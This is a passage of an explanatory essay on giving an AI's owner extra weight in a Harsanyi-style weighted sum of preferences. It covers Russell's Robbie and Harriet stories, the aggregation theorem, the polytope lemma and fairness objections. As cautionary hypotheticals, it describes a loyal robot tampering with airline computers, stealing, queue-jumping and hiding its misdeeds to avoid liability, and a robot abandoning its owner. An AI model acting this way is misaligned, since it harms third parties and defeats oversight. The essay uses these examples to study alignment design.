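# Giving an AI's owner extra weight in a Harsanyi-style sum of preferences

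## The problem of a robot that serves its owner and everyone else

Much of the research on AI alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue what humans intend, starts from the simplest case of one person and one machine. In practice, a machine's actions affect many people, who want different things. Somebody therefore has to decide how much each person's preferences count in the machine's decisions, and whether its owner's preferences count for more than a stranger's.

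Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as it can. The machine starts out unsure what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. But it has to consider everyone's preferences, and these conflict. Russell discusses this conflict in chapter 9 through two stories about a household robot, Robbie, and its owner, Harriet. He had already told versions of both in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a TED talk filmed in April 2017.

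### The delayed plane

The easiest way for a robot to handle many people is to ignore all but one of them. In the first story, Robbie attends only to Harriet's preferences. It reminds her that her husband expects her at seven for their twentieth anniversary dinner. Harriet also has a meeting with the secretary-general at seven thirty, because she overrode Robbie's warning about the clash. She cannot tell the secretary-general that she is too busy, so Robbie has delayed the secretary-general's plane by tampering with the computers. The secretary-general sends her apologies and is happy to meet for lunch the next day.

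Judged by Harriet's preferences alone, this is excellent service. According to Russell, how badly a loyal robot behaves depends on what its owner is like. If Harriet is scrupulous and cares about others, Robbie will never consider the scheme, because she would hate it. If she is indifferent to others, Robbie has no reason to avoid harming them, and might use its spare time to steal from online bank accounts for her. If she is sadistic, the result is worse still. Robbie would look for ways to hurt people and would then have to tell her about the harm, since she cannot enjoy it without knowing about it.

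Russell thinks strict legal liability would not solve the problem. Under such a rule, Harriet or the manufacturer would be responsible for whatever Robbie does, much as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite. This would give Robbie a reason to keep Harriet out of trouble, but Robbie could do that by not getting caught. Russell treats this as a case of what he calls the loophole principle: a sufficiently clever machine with a reason to get around a prohibition will probably find a way.

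Even if the law stopped outright crimes, Robbie would still push into the checkout queue whenever it could, and it would walk past a man having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting. Such acts are, in Russell's words, "strictly legal but become intolerable when carried out on a large scale", and legislatures would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to keep up. Humans mostly don't exploit these loopholes, because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or because they are not ingenious enough to find the gaps. Neither reason would restrain a capable robot that cares only about Harriet. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds the less visible problem that a system serving one person can do so better by knowing more about everyone else, which gives it a standing reason to spy on them.

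Russell concludes that loyal AI will not work unless its designers extend it to take in other people's preferences. Several writers have still tried to preserve loyalty. *AI loyalty* (2020) responds to Russell that an advanced assistant could learn from its user's decisions how much weight to give other people. It would consider them "specifically because its user would", within some hard ethical limits. This helps when the owner is considerate, a case Russell had already granted. If Harriet is indifferent to strangers, her assistant learns to give them no weight, and only the hard limits protect them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, and recommends training AI agents to be loyal except where an action would break the law. The robot's conduct in the queue and heart attack examples would still be allowed, at least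 where the law imposes no duty to rescue.

In his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Russell seems to imagine a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. Hanson argues that if nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for theft and queue-jumping and coordinate to discourage it, and smart robot servants will cause no more cheating than smart human servants do. This is a fair complaint about Russell's story, but it assumes that the other robots can catch what Russell expects Robbie to hide. Neither writer has evidence on that point, because such machines did not exist when they wrote.

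### The trip to Somalia

If ignoring everyone but Harriet fails, the natural alternative is what Russell calls utilitarian AI. The robot adds up the satisfaction of everyone its choice affects, weighting each person equally, and picks the option with the largest total. In the second story, Harriet has solved the moral problems that come from having more than one person on Earth, and robots all over the world now run altruistic and egalitarian algorithms. She comes home after a long day with no lunch and asks Robbie for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, that it is leaving now, and that she should make her own.

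A human cook who declined to fly to Somalia could say that she has her own life to lead, but Robbie cannot use that defence. Russell points out that humans have individual rights that can conflict with a duty to act for others, whereas machines have none; people would expect a robot to give up its existence to save a human life. Any justification for Robbie staying in the kitchen therefore has to come from some claim of Harriet's.

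Russell's argument for giving the owner extra weight is commercial. Harriet may be proud of Robbie and of her part in making it so upstanding, but she spent a small fortune on it and the first significant thing it did was leave for Somalia. Nobody would buy a robot like that, so nobody would build one, and the people in Somalia would get no help from it either. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. The argument only concerns private buyers. A government or a charity might pay for robots that go wherever the need is greatest, and Russell suggests that a society wanting Robbie's help for others may have to compensate Harriet. Robots could also coordinate so that they do not all go to Somalia at once, in which case Robbie might not have to go. Fewer robots would then leave their owners, but some still would as long as urgent needs outnumber robots. Even a designer who thinks that all people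 matter equally therefore has some reason to build robots that favor their owners, if strictly impartial ones would never exist.

Russell writes that Robbie will therefore need "some amount of loyalty to Harriet in particular". He suggests only that the amount might depend on what she paid, and gives no formula. His slides for a 2019 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, list the Somalia problem among the difficulties of having one robot serve many humans. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he still lists how a machine should make decisions that affect more than one person as an open problem.

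### Counting the owner more than once

The simplest way to write down "some amount of loyalty" is to keep the impartial robot's sum and multiply one term in it. The AI maximises

$$w \cdot U_{\text{owner}} + \sum_{i} U_i,$$

where the second part adds up the utilities of everyone except the owner. The number *w* is the owner weight. Everyone else has a weight of 1, which costs no generality, since only the ratio between weights affects what the AI does. At *w* = 1 this is the robot that leaves for Somalia. As *w* grows without limit it becomes the robot that delays the plane, and other people's preferences do no more than break ties.

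Each *U* in the formula is a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the numbers match a person's choices between gambles. Suppose Harriet's utility is 0 for no dinner, 2 for a ready meal and 3 for a cooked dinner. The 2 means that she is indifferent between a ready meal for certain and a gamble that gives her a two-in-three chance of the cooked dinner and otherwise nothing. Multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results gives the gamble's expected utility, here ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 0 = 2, the same as the ready meal. Russell traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 replaced money with utility as the quantity to maximise, and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 derived it from axioms.

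The numbers have no natural unit. Harriet's could be 0, 20 and 30 and still describe the same preferences. The unit doesn't affect what Robbie chooses for Harriet alone, but it matters a great deal once he adds her numbers to somebody else's. For now, suppose that everyone's numbers are already on a common scale.

To put invented figures on the second story, suppose four strangers are in urgent need and each will gain 10 units if Robbie arrives in time. If Robbie leaves at once, it has a 50% chance of arriving in time, which is worth 20 expected units to the four together. If it first heats a ready meal for Harriet, the chance drops to 42.5% and the expected gain to 17 units. Robbie's third option is to stay and cook.

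| What Robbie does | Harriet | Strangers | Sum at *w* = 1 | Sum at *w* = 5 | Sum at *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at once | 0 | 20 | **20** | 20 | 20 |
| Heats a meal, then leaves | 2 | 17 | 19 | **27** | 57 |
| Stays and cooks | 3 | 0 | 3 | 15 | **60** |

An impartial Robbie leaves without preparing the meal. With an owner weight *w* of 5, it heats the meal and then leaves, and with a weight of 20 it stays and cooks properly. Heating the meal gives Harriet 2 units but makes the strangers lose 3, so it is worth doing only if *w* exceeds 1.5. Cooking properly gives her one more unit but makes them lose another 17, so *w* must exceed 17. The owner weight is in effect the most that other people, taken together, may lose for each unit the owner gains.

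All three of these plans are Pareto-optimal, meaning that Robbie cannot change any of them to benefit one person without making another worse off. Staying at home and burning the dinner is not Pareto-optimal, because cooking it properly would be better for Harriet and no worse for anyone else. (Strictly, the term applies to a policy, a complete plan for what the AI will do in every situation it might meet.) Pareto-optimality rules out wasteful plans, but it doesn't determine whether Robbie should stay or go, which depends on the weight. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi concerns why the AI should use a sum and not some other formula.

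The people whose utilities go into the sum are the AI's principals. Economists and lawyers use the word for someone on whose behalf an agent acts, such as an employer or a client. The law of agency distinguishes the principal from third parties, so a lawyer would call Harriet Robbie's principal and the people in Somalia third parties. In the weighted sum they are all principals because the AI acts on behalf of all of them. Harriet differs only in being the owner, the principal who bought or controls the machine. Russell notes another difference from the economists' case, which is that an employer has to give an employee incentives because the employee has interests of her own, while a robot has none. Robbie's designer can therefore write in a weight of 5 without giving Robbie an incentive to respect it.

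It is not always clear who the owner is. Harriet both pays for Robbie and gives it orders, but with agents built on large language models, a company typically deploys the system and writes standing instructions for it, and a member of the public then uses it. *AI Agents and the Law* warns that the company's instructions may be secret and may conflict with the user's, so that an assistant that appears to work for the customer really represents the seller. Someone has to decide whose utility should get the extra weight before choosing how large that weight should be.

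### Two ways to fail

Each of Russell's stories illustrates a failure that we can use to test a proposed weight for the owner's preferences. In *servility*, the AI does unacceptable harm to others for small gains to its owner. The delayed plane is an example, but the man with the heart attack is a clearer one, because the owner gains only a tub of unmelted ice cream. In *abandonment*, the AI leaves its owner's ordinary needs unmet because it can do more good elsewhere.

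Both definitions require judgment, because people will disagree about which burdens are unacceptable and which needs are ordinary, and no formula will settle it. The qualifiers still exclude some cases. If Robbie stops to help the man with the heart attack and brings the shopping home late, it has not abandoned Harriet, because her need for dinner goes unmet for only an hour, not night after night. Taking the last loaf on the shelf for her does not make Robbie servile either. Since neither definition mentions *w*, one can judge whether an AI with a given weight is servile by what it would do, without first assuming that the weight is too high.

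One question is whether this kind of partiality is coherent. An AI that ranks all its options by a single consistent standard seems to need a reason to give one person's dinner five times the weight of anyone else's, and the fact that she bought the AI may not look like the right sort of reason. Russell reports that Harsanyi thought an impersonal agent should weight everyone equally.

The other question is whether any single weight avoids both failures. Hanson doubts that Russell has seen the difficulty. He argues that any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal or cut in line for her, which was the original complaint against loyal robots. For example, at a weight of 5, taking a stranger's money raises the sum whenever the money is worth more than a fifth as much to Harriet as to the stranger, leaving aside the wider fear and expense that thieving robots would cause. Yet in the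 table, a weight of 5 was still too low to keep Robbie at home to cook.

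## Why a coherent AI maximises a weighted sum, and why the weights may be unequal

Robbie's designer could choose many formulas other than a weighted sum. Robbie could multiply people's utilities together, consider only whoever is worst off, or add the utilities and subtract a penalty for inequality. Economists faced a similar choice in defining social welfare. Critics had discredited the old idea that it is a sum of individual utilities, and Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with whatever mathematical function suited one's own values. In 1955, John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* showed that little of this freedom remains once the choices involve risk.

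### What the theorem assumes

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, applied to an AI, has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The AI's preferences between gambles satisfy the same axioms.
- The AI respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the AI, and if one gamble is better for somebody and worse for nobody, the AI prefers it.

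The first of the four axioms, *completeness*, means being able to compare any two gambles. *Transitivity* means that anyone who ranks curry above soup and soup above toast also ranks curry above toast. *Continuity* means that some gamble between curry and toast is exactly as good as soup for certain. *Independence* means that if curry beats soup, then a 50% chance of curry beats a 50% chance of soup, as long as the other 50% leads to the same thing in both cases. Any person or AI that satisfies all four has a utility function of the kind Harriet had for her dinners, although the AI's may be no more than a summary of how it would choose.

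Under the theorem, the AI's utility is a weighted sum of the people's utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. The unanimity premise applies to gambles before anyone knows how they will turn out, and the theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Without that agreement the theorem fails, because respecting what people want beforehand then conflicts with judging the results afterwards (Mongin and Pivato 2018).

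### A proof for two people

The proof in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) needs little more than the arithmetic of probabilities. Its example is Ann and Bob sharing out fruit, but the argument works just as well for Harriet and a stranger named Omar.

We scale Harriet's utility so that her worst outcome is 0 and her best is 1, and do the same for Omar. *V*(*h*, *s*) is the AI's utility when Harriet's utility is *h* and Omar's is *s*. The AI's utility can depend only on these two numbers, because if each person's utility is the same in two outcomes, both people are indifferent between them and the AI has to be indifferent too. We set *V*(0, 0) to 0.

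Start with Harriet alone, and keep Omar at his worst outcome throughout. Harriet is indifferent between having *h* for certain and a gamble that gives her best outcome with probability *h* and her worst otherwise, since that is how her scale works. Omar gets the same thing either way. Both are indifferent, so the AI is as well. Because the AI values a gamble at its expected utility,

$$V(h, 0) = h \cdot V(1, 0) = a\,h,$$

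where *a* is short for *V*(1, 0), the AI's utility when Harriet has her best outcome and Omar his worst. The same argument for Omar gives *V*(0, *s*) = *b s*, where *b* is *V*(0, 1).

Now compare two ways of using a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Good luck together | Harriet has *h*, Omar has *s* | Both have their worst |
| Good luck apart | Harriet has *h*, Omar has his worst | Harriet has her worst, Omar has *s* |

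Harriet has an even chance of *h* in both rows, and Omar has an even chance of *s*. Neither minds which row the AI picks, so the AI must be indifferent between them:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V(h, s) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(0, 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,h + \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,s.$$

Since *V*(0, 0) is 0, doubling both sides gives *V*(*h*, *s*) = *a h* + *b s*, which is the weighted sum.

The argument depends mostly on the coin tosses. Harriet and Omar are each indifferent between the two rows, so under the unanimity premise the AI must be indifferent too. This rules out an AI that cares about equality, or about anything else that depends on how Harriet's fortunes combine with Omar's, because such an AI would prefer one row to the other.

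Dividing the sum by *b* doesn't change the AI's choices, and gives *w h* + *s*, where *w* = *a*/*b* is the owner weight. We can therefore work out *w* from those choices. For example, suppose that anyone who doesn't get their best outcome gets their worst. Then *w* is 5 if the AI is indifferent between a one-in-five chance of giving Harriet her best outcome and giving Omar his for certain.

The proof assumes that any outcome for Harriet can occur alongside any outcome for Omar. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit Michael Resnik with noticing that Harsanyi's own proof relied on this assumption without stating it. *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni 2023) gives a short proof that doesn't need it. Each person's utilities can be written as a vector with one entry for each possible outcome, and so can the AI's. If the AI's vector is not a weighted sum of the people's vectors plus a constant, it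 has a leftover part at right angles to all of theirs. Shifting the probabilities of the outcomes slightly in the direction of that part changes the AI's expected utility but no person's, so the AI has a preference where everyone else is indifferent. That violates unanimity, so there can be no leftover part.

### When the weights are positive, and when they are unique

In the two-person proof, *a* is positive because moving Harriet from her worst outcome to her best benefits her and leaves Omar unaffected. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) shows how the weights depend on the version of unanimity assumed. If the AI only has to be indifferent whenever everyone else is, the weights can have any sign. If it also has to rank one gamble at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. The strong version in the list of premises makes every weight strictly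 positive.

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem used only the rule about indifference. As Hänni points out, an AI that tried to minimise everyone's utility would obey that rule.

Once the units of people's utilities are fixed, the ratios between the weights are unique, as long as people's outcomes can vary separately. If Harriet and her husband have identical utility functions, the ratio between their weights is not unique, because weights of 5 and 1 lead to the same choices as weights of 3 and 3. Because the units are arbitrary, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, one can always choose them so that every weight equals 1. Saying that Harriet counts for five times as much as Omar therefore requires a common scale for their utilities.

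### Why the weights may be unequal

Even if there is such a scale, the proof does not require *a* to equal *b*. Conversely, an AI that maximises the expected value of 5*h* + *s* meets Harsanyi's premises. It satisfies the expected-utility axioms because it maximises the expectation of a single quantity. It respects unanimity because both weights are positive, so any change that helps one person without hurting the other raises the sum. The same reasoning applies to an AI with weights of 1 and 1, so as far as Harsanyi's premises go, an owner-weighted AI is as coherent as an impartial one.

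The aggregation theorem does not imply equal weights, so they need a further axiom. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* also lists impartiality as a separate premise. Mongin observes that moral and political philosophers have rarely defended sums with unequal weights, and that classical utilitarianism always weights everyone the same.

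Harsanyi argued for equal weights by claiming that to judge a society impersonally is to judge it as if one had an equal chance of being anyone in it. The expected utility of that gamble is the average of everyone's utilities, which weights everyone equally. According to a passage quoted in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, he believed that this followed without any additional ethical postulate. But the weights are equal because the chances are equal, so if one were five times as likely to be Harriet as to be any other person, the same reasoning would produce an owner weight of 5. Harsanyi's argument is about how to weight people once one has decided to be impersonal, and it does not show that a robot working for Harriet has to take that standpoint.

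However, an AI can be coherent with arbitrary weights, such as counting left-handed people five times as much as everyone else. The theorem removes one objection to favouring the owner, but a reason to favour them must come from elsewhere, such as Russell's argument that nobody would buy an impartial robot.

### A second route to the sum

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives the weighted sum without assuming that the AI has a preference between every conceivable pair of gambles, an assumption some designers may doubt for a household robot. It starts from policies and assumes only that the AI can choose between them at random before it begins. A policy that flips a coin between two others gives each person the average of their expected utilities under those two.

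We can plot Robbie's three plans on the evening of the trip to Somalia on a graph, with Harriet's expected utility along the bottom and the strangers' up the side. Leaving at once is the point (0, 20), heating a meal first is (2, 17) and staying to cook is (3, 0). A coin toss between leaving at once and heating a meal is halfway between their points, at (1, 18.5). All the possible mixtures of the three plans fill the triangle between the three points. More plans could give a polygon with more corners, and more people would give a polytope, the same kind of flat-sided shape in more dimensions.

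The Pareto-optimal policies lie along the upper-right edge of this shape. Because the shape is convex (it has no dents), one can draw a straight line through any point on that edge with the whole shape on one side of the line. Every point on the line has the same value of *w* times Harriet's utility plus the strangers' utility, where *w* is the line's steepness. No point in the shape lies beyond the line, so none has a higher sum. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights, a result that Critch and Russell call the Polytope Lemma.

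In Robbie's case, the two edges have steepnesses of 1.5 and 17. Robbie's choice changes at these owner weights, because a line with a steepness between them touches the triangle only at the corner for heating a meal.

Some sensible-looking compromises don't maximise the sum at any weight. Suppose Robbie could also leave Harriet a sandwich, which would give her 1 and the strangers 18. None of the other three plans is at least as good for everyone. But tossing a coin between leaving at once and heating a meal gives Harriet the same 1 on average and the strangers 18.5, so the sandwich is not Pareto-optimal once Robbie can randomise.

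The geometry also gives a reason to use the same weight in every decision. Suppose that on Monday Robbie refuses to gain Harriet 1 unit because other people would lose 3, as if her weight were below 3. On Tuesday it gains her 1 unit even though other people lose 8, as if her weight were above 8. If it had made the opposite choice on both days, Harriet would have ended up with the same total and other people would have lost 5 fewer units.

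Weights that vary by subject can lead to a bad choice even in a single decision. A commenter gives an example under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both would rather have the breast cancer cure. Suppose the AI doubles Alice's value for the breast cancer cure because the disease mostly affects women, and Bob's value for the prostate cancer cure because that disease affects men. The totals are then 180 for breast cancer and 210 for prostate cancer, so the AI picks the cure that both of them wanted less. An owner weight that applied only to household matters would carry the same risk.

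If the principals agree about the facts, the AI can use a single fixed set of weights for as long as it runs. Critch and Russell recover Harsanyi's formula as this special case. When principals hold different beliefs, the weights have to change as the AI makes observations.

### Strangers who count for nothing

Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum, but a policy that maximises a weighted sum need not be Pareto-optimal if some of the weights are zero. Critch and Russell allow zero weights, so their lemma that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises such a sum holds in only one direction.

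Suppose Harriet has a weight of 1 and Omar has a weight of 0. Robbie can walk to the shop along the pavement or through Omar's flower bed, and the two routes take equally long. Harriet's utility is the same either way, so both routes maximise the sum and Robbie is indifferent between them. But trampling the flowers is not Pareto-optimal, since the pavement would be better for Omar and no worse for Harriet.

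If every weight is strictly positive, an AI that maximises the sum never chooses a policy when another would help someone and hurt nobody, because the other policy would have a higher sum. This argument fails if Omar's weight is zero, because his loss then doesn't affect the sum. A commenter on *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* draws the same distinction, noting that weights that may be zero guarantee only that no alternative is better for everybody at once.

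Giving strangers a tiny weight is therefore different from giving them none. With an owner weight of a million, Robbie would still walk around the flowers. The designer can also rule out zero weights without losing any Pareto-optimal policy when the attainable utilities form a polytope, which has finitely many corners. Each of those policies then maximises some sum in which all the weights are positive. Staying to cook, for example, is optimal at any owner weight above 17. But a tiny weight gives strangers little protection. At an owner weight of a million, Robbie would probably walk through the flower bed if doing so saved Harriet a second.

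### A rule that picks what everyone likes less

The theorem also implies that other formulas can go badly wrong. Suppose a storm cuts off the electricity to Harriet's and Omar's houses, and Robbie has time for one job. It can try to repair the cable they share, which has a 50% chance of giving each of them 8 units and otherwise gives them both nothing. Or it can install a generator that will fit only one of the houses. Each house is equally likely to be the one it fits, and Robbie can't tell which until it starts. Whoever gets the generator gains 10 units and the other gets nothing.

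| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the cable | 8 and 8 | 0 and 0 | 4 |
| Install the generator | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 5 |

Harriet and Omar both prefer the generator, so an AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will install it unless both weights are zero. Now suppose Robbie's designer dislikes inequality and has programmed it to add the two utilities and subtract the gap between them. Repairing the cable scores 16 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 8. The generator scores 10 − 10 = 0 whichever house it fits. Robbie therefore repairs the cable, even though Harriet and Omar both prefer the generator.

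The post on coherent extrapolated volition uses this kind of result to argue against adding an equality term to an AI's objective. Its author thinks that people value equality because they dislike risk, and that their utility functions already account for this. One commenter replies that we need to know how likely a bad result is before it can decide the question. This is a fair objection for an AI that serves all of humanity, since billions of people will rarely agree about anything. It is weaker for a household robot, because many of the robot's decisions affect only two or three people, who agree more often.

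The designer could add a rule that Robbie takes an option whenever it is best for everybody, but Robbie would then no longer satisfy the expected-utility axioms. A neater repair is to apply the inequality penalty to people's expected utilities instead of to the final results. The cable then gives each person an expected utility of 4 and the generator gives each person 5, so neither option is penalised and Robbie installs the generator. But Robbie now breaks the independence axiom, because it will sometimes value a coin toss above either of the toss's possible results, as some people think it should.

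### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond published the best-known objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. Segal's *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections* illustrates it with one kidney and two patients, who each have a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Giving the kidney to either patient produces a sum of 1. Tossing a coin gives each patient an expected utility of ½, so the sum is again 1. An AI that maximises the sum is indifferent between these three options, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both patients a fair chance.

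The AI has no objection to tossing a coin, but if the toss would do even slight harm by delaying the operation, it will give the kidney to one of the patients outright. With an owner weight, it will reject the toss even when the delay does no harm. If Harriet is one of the patients and her weight is 5, giving her the kidney scores 5, giving it to the stranger scores 1 and tossing a coin scores 3. The AI will therefore always give her the kidney, and would do so even if her weight were only 1.01.

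Weakening Diamond's demand does not make it compatible with the theorem, because even very weak requirements for fair chances contradict the independence axiom, according to *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*.

A common reply, defended by the philosopher John Broome, is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing the kidney in a fair draw is a different outcome from losing it because a machine picked somebody else. If the loser of a fair draw has a utility of 0.1 instead of 0, the coin toss produces a sum of 1.1 and the AI prefers it. This keeps the axioms but creates a problem for Harsanyi's argument, which relies on comparing gambles in which any outcome can have any probability. It is hard to make sense of a gamble in which somebody is certain to lose a fair draw.

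Even so, the reply suits a robot built on Russell's principles. If the patients care about a fair draw, that preference is already in their utility functions and is therefore in the sum. If neither cares, the toss only moves half a unit of expected utility from one patient to the other. This reply will not satisfy somebody who thinks fairness matters whether or not the patients want it.

Building Diamond's preference into a machine also raises a practical difficulty. Suppose the coin favours the first patient. Robbie must now choose between giving that patient the kidney and tossing again, and if it prefers a toss to a certain winner, it will toss again. To stop, it must remember that it has already held a fair draw and treat that as a reason to accept the result. The history of the toss then becomes part of the outcome, much as Broome proposed.

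Commenters on the post about coherent extrapolated volition raise a version of the problem that is more about bargaining than fairness. One agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants the same amount turned into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. Both would gain from an AI that gave each a 50% chance of winning. But no weighted sum makes an AI prefer that lottery to both certain outcomes. At equal weights it is indifferent between them, and at any other weights one agent gets everything. The two could toss a coin first and then build an AI for the winner, but one commenter objects that the compromise would then come from the coin rather than the AI.

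### Whether an owner's robot should satisfy the premises

Each of Harsanyi's premises looks modest, and some critics find it suspicious that together they prove so much. The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* applies the same reasoning to holidays. Suppose that only a holiday's remoteness and duration matter, and that a travel agency sells lotteries between holidays. If a lottery's value, remoteness and duration are each the average over its prizes, then the value of any holiday must be its remoteness plus its duration. The same conclusion would follow whether remoteness was measured in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres, which is absurd. The mistake is to assume that an even chance of travelling 0 or 10,000 kilometres is worth the same as a certain trip of 5,000 kilometres.

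Nobody has to accept that assumption about kilometres, but for preferences it is true by construction. Harriet's utility scale comes from her choices between gambles, so she is indifferent between a gamble and a certain outcome with the same average utility. The criticism is stronger against versions of the theorem that add up how good things are for people, because well-being may not follow the same scale. Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a related objection against Harsanyi.

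Another way to resist the sum is to reject the expected-utility axioms, which real people often violate. This may not be enough, because *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives an additive formula without assuming expected utility theory for either individuals or society. It relies on weak dominance principles, one applied across a risk's possible outcomes and the other across people, though with a fixed population it needs a further, contentious assumption. A follower of Diamond would probably reject dominance across outcomes as well. However the coin lands, one patient gets the kidney and the other does not, so dominance would make the toss no better than simply choosing a patient.

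These premises may not suit a machine that works for somebody. Hänni lists an AI acting for a collection of humans among the theorem's possible applications, but warns that for many items on the list it is not obvious how, or whether, the theorem applies. He also suspects that unanimity is acceptable only when people's preferences concern just their own welfare, and an owner may also care about her neighbours. A commenter on *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* asks why anyone should want a group to be rational in this sense, and points out that starting from bargaining leads to different rules.

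For a robot like Robbie, unanimity is easier to defend than the axioms. Unlike a government, which might have aims that none of its citizens share, Robbie has no interests of its own, so it is hard to see why its designer would want it to choose something that Harriet and everyone else like less. But the designer might want Robbie never to kill, whatever the benefits. That would violate the continuity axiom, because no chance of killing, however small, would be acceptable.

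Completeness is also doubtful, since Harriet may have no settled preference between some outcomes and the AI's designer may not know how much extra weight she should get. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, prove that a form of the sum still holds without completeness. If people's own preferences are complete but the AI's are not, the AI has a range of weights instead of a single set, and it ranks one option above another only when that option does better under every weight in the range. An AI whose owner weight lay anywhere between 2 and 10 could still decide about the trip to Somalia, because heating a meal and then leaving is the best option throughout that range. With a range from 5 to 20, it could rule out leaving at once, but it could not decide between heating a meal and staying to cook.

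## Putting everyone's preferences on one scale

An owner weight is meaningful only if people's utilities share a scale, as the examples so far have assumed. Suppose Robbie's designer records Harriet's preferences about dinner as 0, 20 and 30 instead of 0, 2 and 3, and sets *w* to 1. Leaving for Somalia at once then scores 20, heating a meal first scores 37 and staying to cook scores 30. Robbie heats the meal, exactly as it would with the smaller numbers and a weight of 10, so a designer could advertise the same robot either as impartial or as counting its owner ten times over.

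Robbie's choices depend only on each person's weight multiplied by the unit used to measure their preferences. Suppose Robbie is indifferent between cooking for Harriet and mending Omar's bicycle. Perhaps they want these things equally strongly and Robbie gives them equal weight, or perhaps Harriet wants her dinner half as much as Omar wants his bicycle mended and Robbie counts her double. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, discuss a proposal to infer comparisons between people from the choices of whoever adds up their preferences. They point out that the inferred weights depend on which numbers represent each person's preferences, so we can't use this method to determine which description of Robbie is right.

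The zero points do no harm, since moving one adds the same amount to every option's score. d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, prove a more general result about an AI that looks only at people's utilities. Such an AI satisfies the independence axiom if and only if its ranking survives two changes: moving each person's zero separately, and multiplying everyone's unit by the same number. Robbie's designer therefore doesn't need to know whether Harriet is happier than Omar, only how her gains compare with his losses. (Nash bargaining, which multiplies people's gains instead of adding them, doesn't need even that.)

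### Whether the numbers measure benefit

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark deny that Harsanyi's theorem is about adding up benefits. Sen called it "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it describes a convenient way to write preferences down. Harriet's 2 for a ready meal came from her choices between gambles. Her utility function would be the same whether she likes a ready meal two-thirds as much as a cooked dinner, or likes it only a third as much and hates the risk of going hungry.

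Weymark adds that we don't have to use these numbers even to record preferences. We could square every expected utility, so that the numbers for Harriet's three dinners become 0, 4 and 9. The squares rank all her options, including gambles, in the same order. But if we record Omar's preferences the same way, the AI in Harsanyi's theorem maximises a weighted sum of the square roots of the new numbers. It makes the same choices, but it no longer looks as if it is adding up anybody's good.

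Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take up Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent measure of well-being to add. They imagine an old-fashioned utilitarian who has such a measure and ranks risk-free outcomes by the total of everyone's well-being. Her measure doesn't depend on gambles, and it only has to put each person's outcomes in the order that person prefers. Fleurbaey and Mongin then assume that she can extend her ranking to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's premises.

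By Harsanyi's theorem, her ranking must also match a weighted sum of the utilities that come from gambles. If *x* is Harriet's well-being and *y* is Omar's, this means that

$$f(x + y) = g(x) + k(y),$$

where *g* and *k* turn each person's well-being into their weighted utility, and *f* is some increasing function. Now take one unit of well-being from Omar and give it to Harriet. The total *x* + *y* stays the same, so *g* must rise by exactly as much as *k* falls. The rise in *g* can't depend on where Omar started, and the fall in *k* can't depend on where Harriet started, so both must be the same everywhere. Since this holds for transfers of any size, *g* and *k* are straight lines. Each person's well-being and utility are therefore the same scale, apart from the zero and the unit. If a missed dinner is worth 0 to Harriet's well-being and a cooked one 3, a ready meal has to be worth 2.

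So any AI that meets Harsanyi's premises maximises a weighted sum of people's well-being. A critic can still reject the assumption that the utilitarian's ranking extends to gambles in this way, and anyone who agrees with Diamond about the coin toss will. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept this, and they also concede that the weights may be unequal. The proof determines the shape of each person's scale, but it doesn't give Robbie's designer the rate of exchange between Harriet's units and Omar's, which was already part of the utilitarian's measure.

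### Whether one mind can be compared with another

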